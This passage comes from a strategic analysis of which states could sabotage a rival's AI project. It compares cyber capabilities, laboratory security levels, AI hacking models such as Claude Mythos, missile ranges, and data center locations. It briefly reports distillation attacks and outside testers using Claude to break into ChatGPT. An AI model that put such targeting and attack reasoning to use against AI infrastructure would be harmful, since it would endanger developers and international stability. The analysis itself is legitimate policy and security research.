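The researcher's model assumes that the defender keeps racing after the attack and pays whatever it costs to stay on schedule. Private investors might not do so, and the researcher concedes that strikes would frighten off the investors and insurers behind new data centers, but suggests that a government that saw AI as vital might pay instead. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, so replacing the five largest sites would cost about $170 billion. A US government that believed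 it was racing for survival could find that sum, though Congress would probably contest it.

Electricity may limit recovery more than money does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of competition for data centers and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Replacement chips are of little use without buildings that have power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is slow compared with the six and a half months calculated above. The quick recovery therefore depends on sites that were already under construction and that the attacker left alone.

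Suppliers are a further difficulty. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of American AI security that drew partly on interviews with former cyber operatives and data center executives, found that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data center components.

 A United States at war with China would have to rebuild without them, which the researcher's model leaves out.

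The cut in China's share from 14 to 9 percent is also uncertain. China cannot easily make up for lost imports, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But the United States may allow the imports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's share could then rise, and an attacker would have more Chinese sites to destroy.

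The model covers only the destruction of compute. It leaves out attacks on staff, which would be far harder to present as limited, and cyberattacks that corrupt a training run. The researcher accepts that milder sabotage might deter a state even though strikes on compute would not stop it. The results also depend on AI speeding up AI research. If it doesn't, algorithms will improve more slowly and an attack will cause a longer delay, but rivals will have less reason to attack. Because the estimate of one to five years could be wrong in either direction, it is best treated as a rough guide to scale.

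### Finding the project

States no longer need spy satellites to locate large data centers. Epoch finds them through news reports, company statements, building permits and commercial satellite images. In November 2025 it tracked 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and a year later it tracked 99 with about 46 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images to independently check what companies and permits disclose, and suggests using them to monitor future AI agreements. A small state that wanted to threaten an AI project could use the same images.

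But the public map has large gaps. By Epoch's central estimate, destroying every site on it would leave more than half of the world's AI compute intact. Data centers below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of compute. China is especially hard to map. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. A weak state can therefore learn much more about American projects than about Chinese ones.

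An attacker can know where a data center is without knowing what its chips are doing. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a site, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret. A building full of chips looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or answering ordinary users' questions. Epoch has also made mistakes in estimating size. It once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

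Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that this kind of ignorance could make MAIM fail. Arnold contends that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because new algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than rival American models. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report, and it might come from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying could also cause a crisis, since a state that watches a rival's project closely enough to judge it can probably steal from it too.

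Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge a Chinese AI project. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. China could encourage the second mistake by spreading false information that made its AI look weaker than it was. The CSIS paper also predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses.

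The point about algorithms is persuasive for judging how advanced a project is, but less so for finding targets. As long as the most capable systems need hundreds of thousands of chips, a state can at least see where they could run. It can then attack based on capacity alone, at the risk of destroying many data centers that posed no threat. Without good spies to narrow the list of targets, it has to guess or hit everything, so it needs more missiles or hackers.

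### How much reach is enough?

How much of a project an attacker must reach depends on how long a delay it needs. A state six months behind its rival might be content with a six-month delay. The same delay would be of little use to a state five years behind, or to one that hoped to prevent superintelligence altogether. It also matters how far ahead the developer is. A company or country with a close competitor could lose the race after a short interruption, while one with a long lead could rebuild and still finish first.

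To delay a project that already has its chips by years, an attacker would need a sustained military campaign to find dozens of sites, get through to most of them, and keep destroying their replacements. Very few states could attempt this against any distant country, and the researcher thinks even China could hardly manage a first strike of this kind on the United States. A state that could hit each site only once would mostly delay the project by months.

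An attacker would have to hit far fewer targets if it struck chip factories. The researcher counts fewer than a dozen leading factories for making and packaging AI chips, and expects their destruction to remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. The factories would be slow to replace. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC depends on extremely complex machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. TSMC mainly supplies the United States, so an attacker could badly harm American AI without reaching American territory. The attack would also cut off chips for many other countries, quite possibly including the attacker's own.

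An attack on the factories has to come early, though, when a government has the least evidence that superintelligence is near. The AI Futures Project has forecast that the crucial period will come in 2027 and 2028. If that is right, many of the important chips are already in data centers or will be soon, and a state that waits for proof will have to attack the data centers instead.

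## Which states can reach an AI project by cyberattack?

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project without starting a war will probably consider a cyberattack before a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, and they place covert cyberattack at the milder end of the options. They also class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as a tame problem, meaning one with clear criteria for success. That may be fair for the United States or China, but most states have never carried out a destructive cyberattack of any consequence, and the few that have rarely kept the target out of action for long.

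### Theft, hidden access and lasting damage

A country can be very good at one kind of hacking and poor at another. North Korea, for example, excels at theft. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) estimates that the country's cryptocurrency heists and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. The U.S. intelligence director, quoted in New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*, said that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

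American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Such copying may help a rival catch up, but it doesn't delay the company being copied.

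Holding hidden access means staying inside a network unnoticed, ready to spy or do harm later. British intelligence did this to Belgacom, a Belgian phone company whose customers included the European Commission. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, describes how the British moved deeper into the company in stages during 2010 and 2011. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, got into the networks of US energy, water, transport and communications providers. American agencies said in 2024 that the group had kept access to some of them for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. No public evidence links the group to a blackout or water failure.

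Sabotage deterrence also requires the ability to cause lasting damage on command. The best-known example of sabotage by cyberattack is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear program. By the usual estimate, it wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and carried on enriching. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid did less lasting damage. In December 2015 they cut off more than 200,000 customers for up to six hours, and in December 2016 they blacked out parts of the country again for about an hour. Those were serious attacks on civilians in winter, but an AI developer could lose power for six hours with barely any delay to its work.

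### Why so few states can do lasting damage

Smeets counts more than 40 states that have publicly set up a military cyber command and at least a dozen more that plan to. Very few of these commands do much. Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts* lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the few states that actively conduct cyber operations.

Smeets explains the gap by pointing out that a cyber force needs people, ways of exploiting software flaws, tools, infrastructure and an organization that can put them together. Besides programmers, an operation requires linguists, lawyers, strategists and analysts who understand the target and the people who run it. It may also require spies. The United States and Israel relied on a Dutch agent, posing as a mechanic, for intelligence about the Iranian centrifuges. A cyber force must also rehearse, and military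 commands generally need specially built practice networks to do it. A government can't acquire all this quickly, even if it has already announced a cyber command.

The need for long preparation is a bigger problem for attacks on AI projects than for attacks on power grids, which stay much the same for decades. The Belgacom operation took the British about two years, and Epoch AI finds that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in less time. An attacker who spends two years studying one data center may find that the developer has moved its most important work to a newer one.

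A state also loses its access once the victim finds it. A government can display a missile and still have it afterward, but if it proves that it can get into a rival's data center, the rival will look for the way in and close it. That makes it hard to convince a developer that the threat is real. States with a record of successful attacks can rely partly on reputation. Stuxnet is well known, so the United States doesn't need to reveal which networks it is inside today. A small state with the same access but no such reputation may have to choose between being believed and keeping its access.

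Even the attacker may be unable to predict a cyberattack's effect. According to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, cyber operations tend to look messier and less successful on close inspection than they did in the news. Carnegie Endowment's *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (2022) points to Russia, which has struggled to turn its cyber abilities into battlefield victories in Ukraine. Smeets adds that US Cyber Command might wipe an Iranian oil company's data without changing Iranian foreign policy. That last problem matters less under MAIM, because sabotage only has to delay the project, whatever the victim's leaders think afterward. But the attacker still has to know roughly how long the delay will be, and a developer can reinstall software much faster than it can replace a building full of chips.

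This record covers only the operations that became public, so it would omit a covert attack that the victim took for bad luck. Governments also have good reason to save their best access for a great emergency, which might include a rival on the verge of superintelligence. Cyberattack also has a large advantage over missiles because many data centers run similar software, so a single operation could in principle affect dozens of sites. The most capable states can therefore probably do more than they have shown. There is less reason to suspect hidden capability in a country that has had a cyber command for ten years and done nothing visible with it.

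### How the states compare

Two older rankings tried to measure national cyber power as a whole. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, sorted 15 countries into three tiers. It put only the United States in the first tier and China, Russia, Britain, Israel, Australia, Canada and France in the second. The third included Iran and North Korea. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the United States first in 2022, followed by China, Russia and Britain, with Iran tenth. Both rankings also count things like defense and influence over international rules, so a high rank doesn't mean that a country can wreck a data center.

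The American threat assessment is more recent and more specific. It covers only threats to the United States, so it doesn't rate American, British or Israeli forces. It calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat and Russia a persistent and advanced one, and reports that both are positioning themselves for attacks on the United States. According to a summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the previous year's edition also described China as able to compromise American infrastructure.

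The ratings in this table are rough judgments from the public record.

| State | Stealing from a project | Holding hidden access | Causing lasting damage on command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Strong | Best record, including Stuxnet (with Israel) |
| China | Strong | Strong, as Volt Typhoon showed | Probably considerable, but not publicly demonstrated |
| Russia | Strong | Strong | Demonstrated in Ukraine, with brief effects |
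| Israel | Strong | Strong | Demonstrated against Iran |
| Britain | Strong | Strong, as at Belgacom | Probably some, with little public evidence |
| North Korea | Strong, especially at stealing money | Moderate, helped by workers with false identities | Can disrupt, with no public record of long delays |
| Iran | Moderate | Moderate | Effective mainly against weak defenses |
| Typical small state | Limited | Very limited | Practically none |

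States differ much less in their ability to steal from a foreign AI project than in their ability to do it lasting damage. Many can steal something, but perhaps only half a dozen could plausibly damage a well-defended project for more than a few days.

Even states near the top of the table might struggle to delay an AI project by many months. The American assessment forecasts that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to the US transportation sector. China has prepared more persistently than any other country, and it cares intensely about Taiwan. On the other hand, a leading AI project is much smaller than the American transport system and may be easier to disrupt. The forecast may also be too optimistic. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues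 that the assessment understates cyber risks generally.

Israel's advantage over Iran is the clearest example of a one-way threat in cyberspace. Iran's hackers have hurt poorly defended opponents such as Albania, but in the 12-day war of 2025 Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to respond in kind. Its sympathizers look for easier targets. In March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company in retaliation for US attacks. Such an attack could be a painful punishment, but it wouldn't delay an AI project.

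Smeets warns in *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons* that states with new cyber commands should not expect much help from their allies, so a small state may be unable to borrow the capabilities it lacks. Sharing a tool is risky because a recipient that used it carelessly could reveal it to everybody.

### How well protected are the laboratories?

A state's cyber reach also depends on the target's defenses. The usual scale for these comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The report identifies 38 routes of attack and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each is meant to stop:

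| Level | Strongest attacker that the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organized criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The leading American laboratories are at about level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reads the same report as putting them below it. Outside analysts mostly agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, while the speaker in *Security*,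 a talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few had begun work on level 4. None of these sources puts them at level 5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* holds that current best practice doesn't reach it.

The companies have been trying to improve their security. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from American intelligence agencies to resist foreign spies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, think that companies cannot do this alone and want Washington to treat laboratory security as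 its own responsibility.

These ratings mainly concern theft, so they don't directly measure how easy a project would be to sabotage. A spy who copies a model has succeeded even if the company finds out the next day, but a saboteur has to do enough damage that the company can't recover quickly. Deleting a model achieves little if there are backups. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, an attacker trying to disable the chips they use would also face the cloud companies' defenses, which a laboratory's rating may not reflect.

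Poor protection at the laboratories still helps saboteurs, who need to know what a project is doing and where. A later RAND report applies the five levels to research secrets and finds that these secrets are harder to protect than weights, because the knowledge is spread among so many people. A state that steals such secrets can better judge whether sabotage is urgent.

Level 3 defenses leave a fairly wide group of states able to break in. North Korea and perhaps Iran are more capable than most criminal gangs, so they may be able to steal from a company that the gangs cannot get into. If the laboratories reached level 4, those countries would probably lose most of their access, and only the most capable states could expect to get in, with considerable effort. Better security therefore makes reach more unequal until it is strong enough to keep every state out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*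 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly thwart even institutions with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. MAIM would then lose much of its cyber component. Barnett and Scher want projects to keep out criminals but remain open to disruption by governments. Level 4 might leave projects open to Beijing while shutting out nearly every other government Washington worries about.

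### Does AI narrow the gap?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It restricted access through a program called Project Glasswing, which initially covered a few major technology companies, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first gave only trusted testers access to its strongest functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

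Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview sound formidable, so an outside check was useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well a model could exploit known flaws, and Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in this skill was real and large.

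The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The new model may not explain all of this increase, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

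Two reports about Claude Mythos Preview do not show that it could get into a well-guarded laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that the model's reported breach of almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours was an authorized exercise on government networks, and that the public knows of it only because a senator repeated what a general had told him.

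The obstacles Smeets describes are largely shortages of expert labor, so AI may ease some of them by doing experts' work. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered cyberattacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

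Restricting the best models may not keep them from weak states for long. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* cites a former FBI official who said that hackers were buying American identities to get access, and it adds that some users in China still reach Claude although Anthropic limits access there. Open-weight models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and no government can withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Epoch AI also mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. (Recognizing a flaw in code that someone else has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.)

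The other reading is that AI favors whoever has the best models first. The United States has most of the leading laboratories, and an article quoted in Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* puts China about a year behind. A laboratory can use its newest model to repair its own software before anyone outside has seen the model. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that companies called this opportunity a "defenders' window" in an August letter backed by OpenAI and Anthropic.

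The value of this window depends on how quickly defenders repair their software. Suppose a small state gets an open-weight model in 12 months that is as good as today's best model. A company that needs three months to fix everything today's model can find will finish well before then, but one that needs 18 months will be exposed for the last six. Smeets cites an average of 150 days for manufacturers to produce a patch for industrial control software, which customers then have to install. Rich technology companies with the newest models are likely to be quick, while hospitals and small governments will mostly be slow.

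Washington has had trouble managing its lead. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them on June 12. The order also hurt some American defenders. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), and technology leaders quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The order showed other countries that they can keep the best defensive tools only as long as Washington allows it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, treats the order as a sign of how tightly the United States can control any AI laboratory.

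Cryptography shows the same advantage, and also that it may be temporary. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two AI-assisted advances in attacking encryption and digital signatures, neither of which affected systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a more serious discovery. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. By mid-2027, both plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

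*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the announcement followed a week of confused warnings that sent cryptocurrencies tumbling. American agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". For now, though, the US government and two American companies know about weaknesses in other countries' systems that those countries can't yet examine. A government without a leading laboratory can only follow the advice to upgrade, and small states may be slow to do so. The companies do not expect their knowledge to stay exclusive, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Anyone who repeats the discovery before the rest of the world has upgraded will also be able to exploit these weaknesses.

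The second reading seems closer to the truth for sabotage deterrence. AI will probably help weak states break into many places, but a leading AI project can defend itself with the best AI. Even so, a laboratory whose models are among the best in the world can be breached with a rival's product. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026 outside testers in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT. China is better placed than any small state to exploit such lapses, because it has its own capable models and many experienced hackers. A small state with a good open-weight model may soon be able to steal secrets that were beyond it a few years ago, but it would still need years of preparation, detailed knowledge of the sites and a good deal of luck to keep dozens of data centers out of action for months.

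## Which states can strike a data center in another country?

A state that can hit a rival's data centers with missiles or bombs can delay the rival's AI project more reliably than one that relies on hackers, because destroyed chips take longer to replace than software. Few states can strike over long distances without nuclear weapons, and most of those that can bought their weapons to fight neighbors or sink ships.

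### What a long-range strike takes

How much range an attacker's missiles need depends on where it can fire them from. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) notes in *Golden Dome for America*, a chart of missile threats to the United States, that missiles on aircraft, submarines and ships can reach farther inland if the crew risks a closer approach. A country whose navy can hide off an enemy's coast can manage with a missile that flies 1,600 km, but a country with neither such a navy nor bases near the target may need one that flies 10,000 km.

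The weapon then has to get past fighters, anti-aircraft missiles and interceptors, and it has to be accurate. An ordinary warhead must hit the building, though a nuclear warhead can miss by several hundred meters and still destroy it. Data centers are large and don't move, which helps the attacker. The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) of the mainland. That estimate reflects China's ability to command its forces and find targets as well as the range of its missiles. It concerns operations against foreign forces, many of which move, so China could probably hit a stationary building from farther away.

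The attacker also needs many weapons, because delaying a project by years would require striking several dozen sites. In a made-up example with 30 sites, each site takes four hits to disable and defenses stop half of the missiles. The attacker then needs 240 missiles for the first day, and more later to hit whatever the victim rebuilds.

Lastly, the victim must be able to recognize that the incoming weapons are not nuclear. Otherwise, an attack meant to stop an AI project could start a nuclear war within half an hour.

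### What each state has

China has the world's largest force of ordinary land-based missiles, most of which have fairly short ranges. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in April 2026 (*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*) that China had 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, along with 300 ground-launched cruise missiles and 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By the Department of War's range figures for each class, only the ICBMs can fly farther than 4,000 km.

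The most important exception is the DF-27, which the Department of War lists as a fielded conventional ICBM with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. Erickson (2025), in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, notes that no other country is publicly known to have fielded a conventional ICBM. The capability is new, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said only that China "may have deployed" a conventional hypersonic glider able to reach Alaska. Adams's totals don't show how many DF-27s China has.

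The table compares only non-nuclear weapons. The Chinese ranges come from the Department of War, and the others are rounded public estimates, which vary with the missile's version and warhead weight.

| State | Main non-nuclear weapons | Approximate reach | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Heavy bombers; Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships and submarines | Anywhere, with refueling in the air; 1,600 km from the ship | About 140 bombers |
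| China | DF-26 ballistic missile | 3,000–4,000 km | 550 intermediate-range missiles |
| China | DF-27 ballistic missile | 5,000–8,000 km | Unknown |
| China | H-6 bombers with land-attack missiles | 4,000–5,500 km in all | About 1,000 land-attack cruise missiles of all kinds |
| Russia | Cruise missiles on bombers, ships and submarines | 2,500 km or more from the bomber, which can itself cross an ocean | 300–600 cruise missiles |
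| Russia | Oreshnik ballistic missile | Up to about 5,500 km | Few |
| Britain | Tomahawks on submarines | 1,600 km from the submarine | Dozens |
| France | Naval cruise missiles | 1,000 km from the ship or submarine | Low hundreds at most |
| India | BrahMos cruise missiles | Several hundred km | Unknown |
| Israel | Fighters with tanker aircraft | 2,000 km, as its raids on Yemen showed | Hundreds of fighters, few tankers |
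| Japan | Tomahawks; Japanese-built missiles | 1,000–1,600 km | About 400 Tomahawks ordered |
| South Korea | Hyunmoo cruise and ballistic missiles | 1,500 km, perhaps more | Unknown |
| Iran | Ballistic missiles | 2,000 km | Uncertain since the 2026 war |
| North Korea | Short-range ballistic missiles; cruise missiles | Up to about 2,000 km | Unknown |

The cruise missile totals for China and Russia come from the Defense Intelligence Agency's chart, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, confirms which figure belongs to which country. North Korea also has up to ten ICBMs that can reach the United States, and India has long-range Agni missiles, but both countries built these to carry nuclear warheads.

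Britain and France can reach more targets than their missile ranges suggest because they have nuclear-powered submarines that can cross any ocean. Either country could probably damage a data center within about a thousand kilometers of almost any coast, but neither has enough missiles to keep striking dozens of sites.

Whether a middle power can physically strike an AI project depends heavily on where the project's data centers are. Geography does a great deal to protect those in the United States. The U.S. Intelligence Community counts the country's "vast oceans" and the absence of any rival power in its hemisphere among its advantages. Iran has hit data centers in the Gulf, but it can't reach the American mainland with conventional weapons. Data centers in China are more exposed. Seoul is less than 1,000 km from Beijing, so South Korea can hit some of them from its own soil with missiles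 that couldn't reach Texas. Japan is nearly as well placed.

China does have one valuable AI target close by. The Washington Times (2026) reports that most of China's short-range missiles are within range of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. China could therefore reach the chip factories if it wanted to slow American AI by attacking them. But it would have to attack early, according to the strike model described above, and it would be starting a war over Taiwan.

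### From Beijing to central Texas, and back

Texas has more of the data centers in Epoch AI's database than any other state, and central Texas is about 11,000 km from Beijing. China's DF-26 missile covers little more than a third of that distance at best, and a bomber with land-attack missiles covers half. The DF-27 has a maximum range of 8,000 km, which is too short to reach central Texas even from the nearest part of China, almost 10,000 km away. Erickson writes that at this range the missile covers Alaska, Hawaii and "parts of the continental United States", but those parts are in the west, so Ohio and Virginia are also out of range.

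China would have to carry its weapons closer to the target. The Department of War describes a joint Chinese and Russian bomber patrol in July 2024 that entered the Alaskan air defense zone for the first time, but that zone is far from a data center in Texas. Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* reports that the general in charge of defending North America said fighters under American command routinely intercept approaching long-range bombers. China's H-6 bomber, a large aircraft designed in the 1950s, would be easy to find.

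China could more plausibly strike American data centers from submarines. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that China was beginning to field cruise missiles that could threaten Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast from aircraft, ships or submarines. Chinese submarines would have to cross the Pacific undetected, fire the few missiles they carry from off the American coast, and return home to reload. A handful of submarines might destroy several data centers this way, but they could hardly keep up a campaign.

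Russia has a weaker AI industry than China but is better equipped to strike American data centers with non-nuclear weapons, at least until China fields its newer weapons in large numbers. The same agency judges that Russia can already strike large portions of the United States with cruise missiles, partly because its bombers have practiced for such a mission since the Cold War.

The United States faces the same distance in the other direction, since its stealth bombers are based in Missouri, nearly 11,000 km from Beijing. Its advantage is its hundreds of tanker aircraft and its ring of bases and allies around China. Guam, an American island with a large air base, is only about 4,000 km from Beijing. China also has far fewer large data centers to hit than the United States does, though they are harder to find.

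Reaching data centers in China would still be dangerous for American forces. A ship must come within about 1,600 km of a target to hit it with a Tomahawk missile, and that puts the ship deep inside the zone where the Department of War expects Chinese strikes to work. Some of China's AI capacity is well inland, in places such as Inner Mongolia, so the ship would have to come even closer to the coast. China's DF-26 missile can reach the American bases on Guam, and China has dense air defenses. The United States would therefore have to rely on submarines for targets nearer the coast and stealth bombers for the rest. It has only about 20 B-2s, the type of stealth bomber it has used in war.

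Low American weapons stocks are another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (August 2026) argues that the United States has depleted its arsenal so far that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Fighting off an invasion takes many more weapons than wrecking a few dozen unprotected buildings, so this shortage would not prevent a strike on Chinese data centers. But the strike would use up weapons the United States would want for the war that might follow, so a president would think hard before ordering it.

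### How would the victim know it was not nuclear?

China has hundreds of larger ICBMs that can reach central Texas, and it could physically fit them with conventional explosives. But satellites and radars tracking a missile can measure only its speed and path, not what is inside the warhead. Delaney observes that China's DF-41 and DF-5B do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, and thinks this might make China especially reluctant to try one. Russia would have the same difficulty with its ICBMs.

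One missile heading for Texas might be an accident or a warning, but to disable several dozen data centers, China would have to fire a salvo that looked very much like the start of a nuclear war. An American president would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether it was. China could announce its intentions beforehand, but the president would have to trust a government that was attacking the country. In the condition for deterrence given earlier, China's chance of disabling American sites with these missiles, r, would be fairly high, but its chance of trying, w, would be very low.

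The DF-27 is only a partial answer because it might carry nuclear as well as conventional warheads, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report, which Erickson quotes. Erickson warns that using missile families with both kinds of warhead could lead to misreading in a crisis. The DF-26, which has a shorter range, has the same drawback. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon considers it well suited to delivering a small nuclear weapon.

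Russia showed one way around the problem in November 2024, when it warned Washington shortly before firing an Oreshnik with inert warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Half an hour's notice does little to weaken an attack on a building, which can't move, and it gives the staff time to leave. A warning works less well if the victim has missile defenses to alert or suspects a trick. China and the United States have no warning arrangement like the one between Washington and Moscow, and Korda reports that Beijing has shown no interest in a launch notification system.

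American planners also have to worry that a conventional strike could be mistaken for a nuclear one, because China has been building a system to launch its nuclear missiles on warning. By the Pentagon's account, which Korda summarizes, Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes, probably early enough for China to fire back before the first warhead lands. An American attack with bombers and cruise missiles would be less likely to trigger a Chinese launch, because cruise missiles are slow and the United States has fired conventional ones in many wars. Some risk remains because the B-2 and B-52 also carry nuclear weapons, and the Chinese military might not know which kind was coming. Still, the United States can strike across an ocean in a way that other governments are used to seeing as non-nuclear, and China so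 far has very little ability to do the same.

### The raid on Iran in June 2025

Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025, is the best recent measure of what such a strike takes. Seven B-2 bombers flew for about 18 hours from Missouri, refueling in the air, while others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. The seven dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each, 12 on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles at the third site, near Isfahan. The operation involved more than 125 aircraft, mostly tankers, fighters and surveillance planes supporting the bombers.

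Conditions were unusually good for the attackers. Israel had spent nine days destroying Iranian air defenses, and American commanders said that Iran did not fire a shot at the bombers. American specialists had been studying Fordow for about 15 years. No attacker would have that long to study a new data center, though it would also need less study than Fordow, which is under a mountain.

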